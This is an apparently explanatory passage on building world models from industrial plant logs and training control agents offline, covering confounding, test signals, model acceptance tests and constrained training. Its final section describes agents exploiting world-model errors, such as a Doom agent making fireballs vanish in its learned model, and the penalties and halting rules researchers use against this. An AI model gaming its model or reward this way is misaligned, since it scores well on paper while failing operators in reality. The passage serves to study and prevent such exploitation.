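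Venkatesh and Malikopoulos tested the method on a simulated intensive-care problem with four health states, three treatments and two hidden risk levels. A naive model predicted one step ahead well, but its later predictions drifted. The corrected model had smaller errors from the second step onwards, but the policy learned with it received only about 1.4% more reward. The theorem does not cover this example because it requires an invertible matrix linking the previous observation to the full state. With four observations and eight combinations of health and risk, that matrix has eight rows and four columns, so it has no inverse.

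When hidden causes are present, the effect of a new policy usually cannot be determined from the logs, however many there are. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) explain this in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* and name legacy systems as one source of the problem. Their method calculates an upper bound on the achievable return by assuming the best possible outcome for actions the expert did not take. The bound helps guide an agent that then learns by live interaction, which the replacement proposal is meant to avoid. They also note that confounding is separate from poor coverage, so methods that keep an agent close to well-recorded actions do not solve it.

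### Expert data compared with exploratory data

Even without hidden causes, expert data cover only a narrow range of situations. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* with DreamerV3, a widely used algorithm that trains agents in imagined rollouts. In each of 31 simulated tasks, mostly robot movement and manipulation, one agent learned by acting for a million steps. Other agents then learned only from recordings of those steps.

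The offline agents often did worse than the agent that had collected the data, even though they had the same recordings. They drifted into states that the recordings barely covered, where the world model predicted badly and the policy chose poor actions, which led to more unfamiliar states. In a maze task, the states along the original agent's final path appeared a median of 650 times in its data, compared with 54.5 times for the states along the path of an agent trained offline on the complete recordings.

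To test expert data, Chen and colleagues kept only the second half of the recordings, made after the original agent had gained skill. Agents trained on this half scored lower than those trained on all the recordings, and their world models made larger errors in the states the agents visited. Logs from an ordinary plant controller would probably be even less varied, because the experts in this experiment were still learning.

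Exploratory data fixed much of the problem. The researchers collected it with an agent rewarded for visiting states where several models disagreed. Offline agents trained on this data generally did better than the agent that collected it, and in some tasks they matched an agent that learned the task live. But exploration alone worked poorly on hard tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run using camera images, because many of the recordings had little to do with the task. A mixture of task reward and exploration worked better for the robot task.

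Letting an offline agent collect about 10% of its data itself also restored most of the lost performance. An adaptive version, which collected more only when the world model's errors rose, needed 5.67% on average. This is quick in a simulator, but on a slow reactor it would mean years of live control by a partly trained agent. A plant owner is better off adding the variation to the logs while the expert controller is still running the plant.

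### Logs without recorded actions

Some data historians store sensor readings but not the controller's outputs, and others store the command sent to a valve but not the position it reached. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, proves that recordings of a single policy without its actions cannot generally reveal either the actions or their effects. Recordings from several sufficiently different controllers can reveal both, except for which action is which, and a few labelled examples provide that information.

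The theorem requires at least as many controllers as distinct actions, and the identity of the controller must affect the plant only through its actions. Operator shifts would not count as separate controllers if the night shift also handled a different feed. If the plant is still running, starting to record the actions is far simpler.

### Auditing the logs

An audit should start with who or what chose each action. Engineers divide the logs into periods and list each period's operating mode, controller version and tuning, manual overrides, set-point changes, faults, maintenance and times when an actuator was at its limit. For each source of variation, they ask what information the person or program had at the time and whether the historian stored it. Operators' shift notes and the controller's source code are more useful here than statistics. In the feed sensor example, no test on x and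 u could have revealed the hidden cause, but the result could have been rejected on physical grounds because it implied that the heater cools.

Manual overrides are not always good evidence. An operator who moved a valve on a fixed schedule created useful variation, but one who moved it because of a strange noise may have created a confounded record. Retuning the controller also helps if the plant stayed the same, but engineers often retune because the plant has changed.

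Automatic screening can then find the periods worth examining. Bittencourt and colleagues developed an algorithm that applies four tests in order of cost:

1. Did the set-point change, or the input if the loop was in manual mode?
2. Did the output vary noticeably?
3. Can the equations for the model's coefficients be solved without magnifying small errors?
4. Do past inputs improve the prediction of the output beyond what past outputs already provide?

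The fourth test is necessary. In one period from a temperature loop in manual mode, the input hardly moved while an outside disturbance drove the output, and the period passed the first three tests but failed the fourth.

The researchers ran the algorithm on 37 months of data from 195 control loops at a chemical plant. It found every known identification experiment but selected only about 1.45% of all samples. Almost all the selected periods under automatic control came from flow loops, whose set-points changed often. The 50 temperature loops supplied only 41 such periods, averaging 19 minutes each. The algorithm selects data that suit simple models of single loops. A world model of a whole plant has more to learn, so the useful share of the logs is unlikely to be larger.

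The next step is to measure excitation directly. Engineers train a predictor of the expert's action, using exactly the information that the world model will receive as its state, and test it on periods it has not seen. The variance it fails to predict is the leftover variation from which a model can learn the effect of actions. For the expert that follows u = −0.4x, it is zero. For a simple linear model with independent disturbances, the standard error of b is approximately

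s_w / (s_u √N),

where s_w is the standard deviation of the disturbance, s_u is that of the leftover action, and N is the number of records. If the disturbance in the temperature plant is spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, s_w is about 0.115. With s_u = 0.02 and 10,000 records, the standard error is 0.058, so the 95% range for b runs from about 0.39 to 0.61.

Engineers should repeat this calculation for each operating mode and load level, because a valve that has a strong effect at low flow may do little at high flow. They should also compare the recorded actions with those a better controller might take. At x = 0.5, the best action differs from the expert's by 0.7, which is 35 times the leftover standard deviation of 0.02. A linear model can extrapolate that far if the plant is linear, but a neural network has no data there to learn from, even if the estimate near the expert's action is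 excellent.

### Test signals and the claim of learning from observation

If the audit finds too little independent variation, engineers can add a small test signal while the expert stays in control. For example, if they randomly raise or lower each heating correction by 0.1, they need about 530 steps, or 11 days at half-hour intervals, to estimate b with a standard error of 0.05 (10% of its value). This signal raises the mean squared deviation by 19% during the test. Halving it would quadruple the test's length to about 44 days.

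Engineers can check that the test signal is safe before they know which model is true. Under all three models in the table, the expert reduces a deviation of 1 to 0.7, and the disturbance adds at most 0.2. The test signal adds 0.05 if heating has an effect of 0.5 in either direction, and 0.1 if the effect is 1.0. The total never exceeds 1, so the deviation stays within the limit. This check requires an upper bound on the effect of heating, which engineers must get from physics or equipment data because they cannot derive it from the logs.

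Keeping the expert in control may even improve the data. Söderström, Ljung and Gustavsson showed in *On the Accuracy Problem in Identification* (1975) that experiments under feedback can be more accurate than experiments without it when the output may vary only by a limited amount. Random signals also work better than a comparison of old tunings when there are slow disturbances. The signal is unrelated to the disturbance, so the estimate of b stays correct even if the estimate of a does not. Shardt and Huang caution that large or random signals can disturb production and alarm operators, and for simple plants they suggest steps or sine waves on the set-point instead.

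Injecting a test signal is an experiment on the plant, so the agent no longer learns from observation alone. The changes are small and the old controller keeps running, which makes the test much less risky than letting an untrained agent explore, but the owner still has to approve it and accept its cost. For a plant with a fixed rule and constant set-points, such a test may be the only way to learn what the actions do. A supplier who promises a replacement from existing logs should therefore have to show where the necessary variation came from.

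## Building the world model and measuring its errors

Once the logs contain enough independent variation, engineers can fit the world model. They must choose what it predicts, how long each time step lasts, how much of the past it uses and what kind of function it is. They must then estimate its errors, even though the agent will use it for states and actions that are not in the logs.

Much of the detailed evidence comes from a walking robot rather than an industrial plant. In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a neural network to predict the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and trained a walking policy inside that network. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the network, trained about 100 versions and measured where they failed.

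### What to predict, and how often

The model must predict every measurement the agent will observe, every variable that has a limit, and whatever the reward depends on. If the reward is a known formula, such as −x² in the temperature plant, engineers should calculate it from the predicted state, as Li and colleagues did, because a learned reward would add errors for the agent to exploit. The model should also predict shutdowns, so that an imagined rollout ends where a real run would. Variables that the agent cannot influence, such as the weather, can come from the records.

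The time step should match the interval at which the agent will act. A much shorter step makes prediction look easier than it is. Over a half-hour step, the temperature plant keeps 90% of a deviation. Over one minute it would keep 99.65%, so a model that always predicts "no change" would be off by only 0.35% of the deviation. But a five-hour rollout would then take 300 predictions instead of 10, each building on the last.

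Engineers also have to match each action to the state it produced. Singh found that the robot model's published evaluation code supplied every command one step late, which raised the one-step error by 55%. The mistake wasn't obvious from the code or summary plots, but it was visible in the recording, where all commands and joint speeds dropped to zero in the same row whenever the robot was reset. A plant's data historian may store a command and its effect with inconsistent timestamps, and a start-up or trip can reveal the offset.

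### Memory for delays and unmeasured states

Current measurements are rarely enough to predict the next ones. If a heating command takes three steps to have an effect, the model needs at least the last three commands. Past data also contain information about quantities no sensor measures, such as the temperature of a vessel wall. Bloor and colleagues describe a polymerisation controller whose designers added past data to the state to handle delays.

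The model can use a fixed window of past states and actions, or a hidden state that it updates at each step. In *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics*, the window-based model needs a stretch of past states and actions to begin a rollout, while the state-space model needs only an initial condition. The agent needs memory too, since a policy that receives only the present temperature cannot allow for heat already on its way.

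In the robot study, longer histories reduced the error, but the benefit levelled off, and Li and colleagues settled on 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds. With plant logs, a longer history also requires more variation in the set-points.

### Choosing a model family

A probabilistic network predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number, instead of a single value. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the predictions follow a Gaussian distribution, and training maximises the probability of the recorded next states and rewards. This is the same as minimising

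L = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ (yᵢⱼ − μᵢⱼ)² / (2σᵢⱼ²) + ln σᵢⱼ + ½ ln 2π ],

where i runs over the N records, j runs over the predicted numbers, and yᵢⱼ is the recorded value. The network computes μᵢⱼ and σᵢⱼ from the state and action in record i. The first term penalises errors that are large compared with σ, and the second penalises a needlessly large σ. For a prediction that is off by 0.1, the loss without its constant is −1.8 if σ is 0.1, about 45 if σ is 0.01, and about 0 if σ is 1. Overconfidence therefore costs much more than caution.

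The robot model's published code draws a random sample from the predicted distribution, which has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and penalises the sample's squared error against the observed value y. On average this loss equals (μ − y)² + σ², so it is smallest when σ is zero, however noisy the data. Singh found that the trained model's σ was 1,827 times smaller than its actual one-step error.

An ensemble consists of several such networks trained on the same logs. Their σ describes the noise in the plant, while disagreement between their means shows where the logs don't determine the prediction. Ensembles suit ordinary tables of sensor data and require no knowledge of the process. But disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the networks share. In the earlier example, where the feed sensor was not recorded, every network would wrongly learn that heating cools the plant, and their predictions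 would agree closely.

Recurrent latent models, the kind Dreamer uses, compress the measurements into a hidden state and predict how that state evolves. Krinner, Aljalbout and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models*, set out the usual loss, a weighted sum of three parts:

- The prediction loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded measurements, the reward and whether the run continued.
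- The dynamics loss trains the model to predict the next hidden state before it receives the next measurement.
- The representation loss pushes the encoder towards hidden states that are easier to predict.

This family of models suits plants with cameras, hundreds of correlated sensors or important unmeasured states. The hidden state has no direct physical meaning, so engineers can check only the decoded predictions. Training is also slow, although Krinner and colleagues trained the world model up to ten times faster on drone-flight tasks by processing whole sequences in parallel.

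A Koopman model describes a plant using functions of its state that evolve linearly, even if the state itself does not. Suppose x′ = 0.9x and y′ = 0.5y + x². The second equation is nonlinear in x, but adding x² as a third variable makes the system linear, because x² shrinks to 0.81x² at each step. Engineers can then check stability from the eigenvalues of a matrix, and MPC can use the model efficiently. However, most plants have no exact, finite set of such functions. The common form also gives each actuator the same effect in every state, so it poorly represents a valve whose adjustments have little effect at high flow.

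Mironova, Hirlaender and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman-Stabilised World Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Accelerator Control*, trained policies offline in a partly Koopman-based model of a particle accelerator. The policies matched or beat a PPO agent trained in the physics simulator, but the researchers ended the PPO agent's episodes whenever it strayed from expert-like behaviour. The training data also came from the simulator rather than from the accelerator's logs.

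The last family builds in known physics, such as mass and energy balances, and learns only the unknown parts. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, argue that models without such constraints can produce futures that look convincing but are physically impossible. Physical structure can also make up for missing variation in the logs. But engineers should enforce only relations that hold exactly. In the robot model, rescaling the predicted gravity direction to its correct length reduced the long-range error by 3.5%. Singh found that forcing the joint angles to follow the predicted joint speeds, a relation that holds only approximately at that sampling rate, multiplied the error by 2.3. A plant's mass balance is similarly inexact if one stream has no flow meter.

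For a plant with known balances and a few dozen sensors, a sensible first attempt is a physical model plus a small probabilistic ensemble that learns the physical model's remaining error. This combination has fewer unknowns than a neural network alone, and engineers can inspect its main parameters.

### Why one-step accuracy is a poor test

A one-step test cannot distinguish two models that have the same error after one step but different errors after many. For example, a slow tank might keep 99% of a deviation at each step, while one model predicts 98% and another predicts 100%. Both models are off by one percentage point after one step. After 100 steps, the tank has kept 37% of the deviation, but the first model predicts 13% and the second predicts 100%. The second model's error is then 2.7 times as large as the first's.

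Neural networks show the same problem. The usual training method, teacher forcing, starts each prediction from the true recorded state, but during a rollout the model has to start from its own slightly wrong predictions. Singh compared teacher forcing with training on the model's own rollouts, and separately removed 30% of the weights from trained models. The last column below shows what share of its advantage over a "no change" forecast each model kept.

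| Steps ahead | Error with teacher forcing, relative to rollout training | Advantage kept after removing 30% of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 24 | 1.5 | 83% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 39% |
| 368 | 5.0 | −41% |

The robot's policy is trained on predictions that run 100 steps ahead. At that distance, teacher forcing has no advantage and the smaller models are noticeably less accurate, although a one-step test favors teacher forcing and shows almost no loss of accuracy in the smaller models. In the warehouse study too, errors that looked small after 10 steps were about 100 times as large after 100.

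Results were similar for a real plant. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, modelled a Canadian water treatment plant with 480 sensor channels, each recorded once per second. They ran four models for 30,000 steps, or about eight hours of plant time. On most of the sensors examined, two neural networks trained on one-step errors collapsed after roughly 50 to 100 steps, less than two minutes. Models that copied what had followed the most similar moments in the recorded data did better.

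The copying models are stable because their predictions never leave the recorded data, but this makes them unsuitable for judging new actions. The water-plant models only predicted sensor readings and ignored actions. In the temperature plant, every record satisfies u = −0.4x. For x = 0.5 and u = −0.5, the closest record has x = 0.60 and leads to about 0.42 on average. For x = 0.5 and u = 0, the closest record has x = 0.43 and leads to 0.30. The model therefore predicts a higher temperature with cooling than without it, although the true values are 0.20 with cooling and 0.45 without.

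### What a small error guarantees about the return

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model calculates them exactly. The discounted return then lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Let ε be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states (the total variation distance). Let D be the largest difference, over all starting states, between a policy's true return and the return the model predicts for it.

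Each return is the immediate reward plus γ times the average return from the next state. The immediate rewards are identical, so the difference has two sources. The model may put a share ε of the probability on the worst next state when it belongs on the best one, which changes the average by at most ε/(1 − γ). The returns from the next state may also differ already, by at most D. Therefore

D ≤ γ [ε/(1 − γ) + D], which gives D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

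With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 99. The highest possible return is 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing even for a model that is 99% right at every step.

This standard bound overstates the danger because it counts the same misplaced probability repeatedly. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved that the difference is at most

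1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

or 49.7 in the example. No smaller bound is possible. A plant might stay in a state with reward 1 forever, while the model predicts a 1% chance at each step of moving to a state with reward 0 and staying there. An agent that is optimal in the model can fall short of the truly optimal policy by up to twice the bound, so the guarantee for the trained agent is a loss of no more than 99.5 out of 100.

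An ε of 0.01 is also hard to achieve. If the temperature plant's disturbance is spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, a constant prediction error of only 0.004 produces an ε that large. A shorter horizon tightens the bound much more than a modest gain in accuracy does. With γ = 0.9, which Chan and colleagues used for their reactor, the tighter bound is 0.83 out of 10. Most models will do better than these worst cases, but engineers need other evidence to show that theirs does.

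The bound also requires ε to hold wherever the agent goes. A version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the error over the states and actions that the agent's own policy visits in the model. The expert's logs cover a different set of states and actions, so held-out logs could not expose the (0.5, −0.5) temperature model, in which heating cools the plant.

In Singh's experiments, policies that failed moved 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as a trusted walking policy. Engineers can reduce the gap by using test signals and physical knowledge, and by limiting how far the agent may depart from the logs.

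### Training a model on its own predictions

The Robotic World Model trains the network under the conditions in which the agent will use it. The network reads 32 recorded steps, predicts the next state, and then uses that prediction as input for the following one. It repeats this for N = 8 steps, with the recorded actions throughout. The loss is

L = (1/N) Σₖ αᵏ [ Lₒ(ôₜ₊ₖ, oₜ₊ₖ) + L_c(ĉₜ₊ₖ, cₜ₊ₖ) ],

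where k runs from 1 to N. Lₒ measures the error in the predicted sensor readings ô, and L_c the error in extra signals ĉ, such as whether a foot touches the ground. The factor α can reduce the weight of later steps, though Li and colleagues set it to 1. Because the later errors depend on the earlier predictions, training also adjusts how the network responds to its own mistakes. The steps must run in sequence, so a larger N makes training slower.

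In simulated tasks with robot arms, four-legged robots and humanoids, the model had lower errors than a simple feed-forward network, a Dreamer-type model and a transformer. But the researchers trained those three with teacher forcing. When they instead trained the Dreamer-type model on its own predictions, it performed about as well as their model. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the training method than for the network.

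Singh's replication supports the method. At 368 steps, training on rollouts gave lower errors than teacher forcing on all ten held-out recordings. Models trained to predict one or two steps ahead amplified small errors, while rebuilt models trained to predict eight or more steps ahead damped them. But small deviations can grow into a runaway in a real reactor, and a model that damps every deviation would hide it. The originally published robot model predicted well even though it amplified small errors.

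A model can also avoid feeding its predictions back one at a time by predicting several future steps together. *World Models* reports that the Diffusion World Model, which does this, performed 44% better than one-step models on a standard set of offline tasks.

The policy trained in the Robotic World Model walked on the real ANYmal D without further training. It scored 0.90 for following speed commands, the same as a policy trained in a detailed physics simulator. Li and colleagues pretrained the model on 6 million recorded transitions, while the simulator-trained policy needed 250 million simulator steps.

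But all the training data came from simulation. The researchers first trained the model on recordings of several policies under varied physical conditions, then refined it with new data collected while the agent controlled one simulated robot. During that phase, the agent exploited small model errors and failed more than 20 times on average. The hardware test is therefore good evidence that a policy trained in a learned model can control a real machine, but not that passive logs are enough to build the model.

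A follow-up, *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025), comes closer to the replacement proposal. The researchers collected about an hour of data (180,000 transitions) from the real robot while an existing policy controlled it. They chose its speed commands at random, which provided independent set-point changes that ordinary plant logs often lack. Policy learning from the real data alone was still not fully stable, partly because the robot did not record foot contacts, and the researchers recommend adding simulated data.

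### Learning action effects from designed experiments

*Learning Actionable World Models for Industrial Process Control* (Yan, Abdulkadir and colleagues, 2025) describes a small, planned experiment on a factory's injection-moulding machine, which presses melted plastic into a mould. A sensor in the mould records the pressure during each cycle. For each of two products, the researchers tested three levels each of holding pressure, injection speed and mould temperature. They recorded ten cycles for each of the 27 combinations, which added 270 cycles of data per product.

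Their model compares two pressure curves and predicts which change in the settings turned one into the other. It also learns to predict how a change in settings alters a compressed version of the curve. The researchers trained it on the eight most extreme combinations of settings and tested it on the other 19. The predicted direction of change was off by an average of 18° for one product and 12° for the other, where 0° is perfect and 90° means the prediction is unrelated to the true change.

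The training set contained only 80 ten-second cycles, about 13 minutes of production, not counting the time the machine needed to settle after each change. Because the engineers chose the settings themselves, these cycles reveal effects that years of passive logs might miss.

The error rose to 35° when the model was trained on only four combinations of settings, a baseline and one change to each setting, because the data included no case where two settings changed together. The paper lists identical results for both products in this test, so one set may be a copying error. Pretraining on a third product reduced the error from 18° to 11° for one product but raised it from 12° to 24° for the other, so reusing a model from a similar plant may make predictions worse.

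The study does not provide a world model ready for training an agent. The researchers recorded each combination after the process had settled, so the data contain little about how the machine moves from one state to another. They also rule out fully automatic control in this setting because the model may attribute an abnormal curve to excessive holding pressure when the sensor needs cleaning.

### An acceptance test

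Engineers should set the pass marks before running the test, and reserve data not used to fit the model or choose between versions. These data should cover whole periods and at least one whole operating mode, such as a product or load level. Randomly chosen records are not enough, because each has near-copies in the training data from a few minutes earlier or later. For the same reason, engineers should count independent stretches of data rather than individual records. Singh found that an early analysis had treated 3,200 overlapping sequences as independent, although they came from only four stretches. Coblin and colleagues began their test periods one week, one month and three months after the training data, to include changes in weather, filters and sensors. If the model fails in a reserved mode, the agent should not operate there.

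The model then starts from a point in the reserved data and runs on the recorded actions, using its own predictions as inputs, for at least as long as the agent's imagined rollouts. Engineers measure the error for each variable separately, because an average over all sensors can hide a bad prediction of the one that matters. They then compare each error with that of a "no change" forecast. In Singh's tests, the teacher-forced model became worse than "no change" after 29 steps. When the plant oscillates, a small timing error can make a good prediction look bad. Coblin and colleagues therefore also used dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the time axis to align two curves before comparing them.

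A model can pass this test even if its predictions depend little on the actions. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a reproduction of the robot model, replaced the recorded actions with those from another sequence. The error rose by 73% one step ahead and by 349% at 100 steps, so the model depended on its actions. If such a swap hardly changes a model's error, the model is useless for training an agent. A large increase doesn't prove that the model predicts the actions' effects correctly, because a model in which heating cools the plant would also react strongly to the swap.

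The next check is a step test inside the model. Starting from steady conditions, engineers raise one actuator, keep the others fixed and run the model. They compare the direction, delay and final size of the response with a heat or mass balance, equipment data or an old commissioning test. In the true temperature plant, one unit of extra heating eventually raises the temperature by 5. The (0.5, −0.5) model predicts a fall of 1. The (1.1, 1.0) model predicts a temperature that rises forever, which is impossible in a vessel that loses heat. Both models fail the step test even though they matched the logs exactly. Engineers should repeat the test at several loads and for every actuator the agent will control.

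The owner can also run the trusted expert controller inside the model. If it produces more alarms, wider swings or different energy use than in the logs, the model is wrong. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the published robot model on data from a second physics simulator. All 18 became more accurate one and eight steps ahead, yet policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk properly. Running a trusted walking policy inside each model ranked the models much better than eight-step error did. However, all the models came from the same original, so the test may partly have measured how far each had moved from it. This check cannot replace the step test for a plant, because all three temperature models pass the check.

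To test calibration, engineers count how often the recorded value falls within the model's predicted uncertainty range. For a Gaussian prediction, 68% of values should fall within one standard deviation and 95% within two. The published robot model's uncertainty was estimated from the disagreement between its five predictions. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation, although larger disagreement still went with larger errors, with a correlation of 0.90. Singh largely corrected the one-standard-deviation figure by multiplying the uncertainty by a different factor at each horizon, but the corrected two-standard-deviation range still covered only 84% of outcomes at 100 steps. That shortfall is serious for a plant with hard limits, because rare large errors are what cause the plant to exceed those limits.

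Finally, engineers replay past faults. They start the model shortly before each recorded trip, stuck valve or loss of cooling, supply the actions that followed, and check whether it predicts the same outcome in time. The robot recordings contained no falls, and in models trained on them, at most 0.2% of imagined episodes ended in a fall, although the same policies fell in every episode in the physics simulator. Logs from a good expert controller may also lack examples of faults. If a fault is missing from the logs, engineers must represent it with physical equations or a separate simulator, or end imagined rollouts before the plant reaches those conditions.

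Any later change to the model requires repeating the whole test. Only 20 fine-tuning steps at the original learning rate made the robot model unfit for training a walking policy, even though its short-range errors fell.

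## Training the agent without letting it exploit the model

Training favours any behaviour that earns a high return in the world model, whether that return comes from how the plant works or from a mistake in the model. Engineers therefore have to build safeguards into the training.

### The training loop

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the training loop that most current methods share. The world model stays fixed while training adjusts the policy π and a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

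1. Draw a starting state from the logs.
2. Let the policy act in the world model for k steps, and store each state, action, reward and next state.
3. For a mixture of stored and logged steps, move Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).
4. Adjust the policy towards actions with a higher Q.
5. Repeat with the new policy.

Step 3 uses one estimate to correct another, which researchers call bootstrapping. Suppose a rollout of the temperature plant goes from x = 0.5 to x′ = 0.1 with a reward of −0.01, and the current estimate for x = 0.1 is −0.05. With γ = 0.9, the target for x = 0.5 is −0.01 + 0.9 × (−0.05) = −0.055.

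The number of steps k in each rollout is usually small because prediction errors build up. Starting states should come from every part of the recorded runs. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) points out that rollouts that always start at the beginning of a run rarely reach the later states accurately. If the agent has a memory, each rollout also needs the recorded history before its starting state.

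### Why limits belong in constraints

The reward that *HOFLON* uses for starting up a simulated polymerisation reactor is a typical example:

r = α[−e + exp(−e/σ²)] + Δe − λ₁(Δu₁)² − λ₂(Δu₂)²

Here e is the squared error in polymer concentration and temperature, both scaled so that the target is 1, and Δe is the reduction in e since the previous step. The exponential is a bonus for being very close to the target. With σ = 0.05, the bonus is 0.37 when one variable is 5% off and 0.02 when it is 10% off. The last two terms discourage abrupt changes in the initiator feed and the coolant temperature.

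This reward treats a temperature 10% too high the same as one 10% too low, although only the high one risks a runaway reaction. Engineers could add a penalty for crossing a temperature limit, but the agent would still accept violations whenever the extra reward exceeded the expected penalty. Suppose running hotter earns 1 extra unit per step and crosses the limit in 1% of steps. With a penalty of 50 per crossing, the expected penalty is 0.5 per step, so the agent runs hotter. The penalty has to exceed 100 to prevent this. If the product's price doubles, it has to exceed 200, so a commercial change would weaken a safety limit without anyone deciding to do so.

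A constraint keeps the two apart. The agent must

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ C,

where the cost c might be 1 whenever the plant breaks a limit and 0 otherwise. A common training method subtracts μc from the reward, raises μ while the agent exceeds C, and lowers it otherwise. Engineers then state the limit, and the algorithm finds the price that enforces it.

Setting C to zero rules out violations at every step, because costs are never negative and so cannot cancel out. This only works if the disturbances have a known bound. In the temperature plant, setting C to zero gives the same ±0.8 limit on the predicted next deviation as in the MPC example. But even this strict constraint applies only to the model's predictions, and a wrong model can predict that a dangerous action is safe.

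### How an agent exploited a video game model

Model exploitation means that the agent scores well in the world model by using the model's errors, and so does badly on the plant. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early and unusually clear demonstration, using a version of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded random play, trained a world model on the recordings, and then trained an agent entirely inside the model. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counted as solving the task.

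In early trials, the agent learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from shooting or made a fireball disappear as it began to form. Neither trick worked in the real game. The agent had access to the model's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find.

The researchers made the model harder to exploit by raising its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its predictions are.

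| Temperature setting | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Of the five agents, the one that scored highest in the model scored lowest in the game, slightly below random play's 210. The agent trained at the best setting, 1.15, beat the previous leading entry's score of 820, but Ha and Schmidhuber could identify that setting only by playing the real game.

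An agent that learns on the real system partly corrects such errors. Chen and colleagues explain that when its model predicts a high reward somewhere, the agent goes there and collects data that improves the model where it was wrong. An agent trained offline can't correct its model this way because it collects no new data.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The best-known remedy reduces the reward wherever the model may be wrong. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward with

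r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The formula comes from a version of the earlier return-error bound that adds up the errors along an imagined rollout. If rewards are at most r_max in size, u is never smaller than the error in the predicted probabilities, and λ = γr_max/(1 − γ), then the penalised return in the model never exceeds the true return, so an agent that increases its penalised return raises the guaranteed minimum for its true return.

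By the same reasoning, the agent can't be worse than any other policy by more than twice that policy's total penalty. The expert controller stays where the model is accurate and incurs little penalty, so in theory the agent should at least roughly match it.

The theoretical λ is often too large to use. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 produces a penalty of 0.99, almost as large as the maximum reward. Yu and colleagues therefore set λ by hand. They also replace the error bound with the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, a heuristic that they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee.

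MOPO's original penalty measures predicted noise, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically the disagreement between models. In the temperature plant, the disturbance is equally large whatever the action, so accurate noise predictions would produce the same penalty for a safe action as for a dangerous one. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) instead penalises uncertainty due to missing data, and combines this penalty with PPO to train policies for real robots.

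MOPO works best with varied data. On a standard set of simulated robots, it beat all the methods it was compared with when the recordings covered an agent's training history, but did much worse when they came from a single partly trained policy. On those recordings, it scored 17.8 for the walking robot, against 81.3 for a method that keeps the agent close to the recorded actions. A random policy scores 0 on this scale and an expert scores 100. Yu and colleagues suspect that the recorded actions were too similar for the model to generalise. Expert controller logs usually lack variety in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also observes that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the logs contain it.

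### Ending rollouts in unknown regions

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, stop the rollout instead. They train several models and measure the largest difference between any two predictions:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

If this exceeds a threshold, the state and action count as unknown, and the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT. The agent can never leave HALT and receives a reward of −κ at every step there.

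The −κ is essential when rewards are negative. In the temperature plant, the reward at each step is −x², so if rollouts ended on reaching the unknown region, the agent could avoid all future negative rewards by going there. Within the limits, the worst reward is −1, so κ should be at least 1. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, entering HALT gives a total discounted reward of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, the same as staying at the limit forever.

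Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL with and without HALT. Without HALT, the agent improved at first, but on three of the four simulated robots its real performance fell after a few hundred policy updates as it over-exploited the model. With HALT, performance rose steadily, and the imagined return never substantially exceeded the true return. MOReL averaged 64 on the robot benchmark, compared with 37 for MOPO, although MOPO did better on some datasets.

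Yu and colleagues prefer a gradual penalty because it lets the agent take a few uncertain actions and then return to familiar conditions. In a plant, whether to allow this depends on what the agent may encounter in the unfamiliar conditions. A new combination of flow rates may be worth trying, but a reactor temperature higher than any in the logs probably isn't.

### The penalty on the temperature plant

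The three models of the temperature plant all fit the logs exactly. At the expert's action, u = −0.4x, they all predict 0.7x, so there is no disagreement to penalise. At u = +x, they predict 1.4x, 2.1x and 0. In the third model, heating wrongly cools the plant, so an agent trained in it would choose u = +x.

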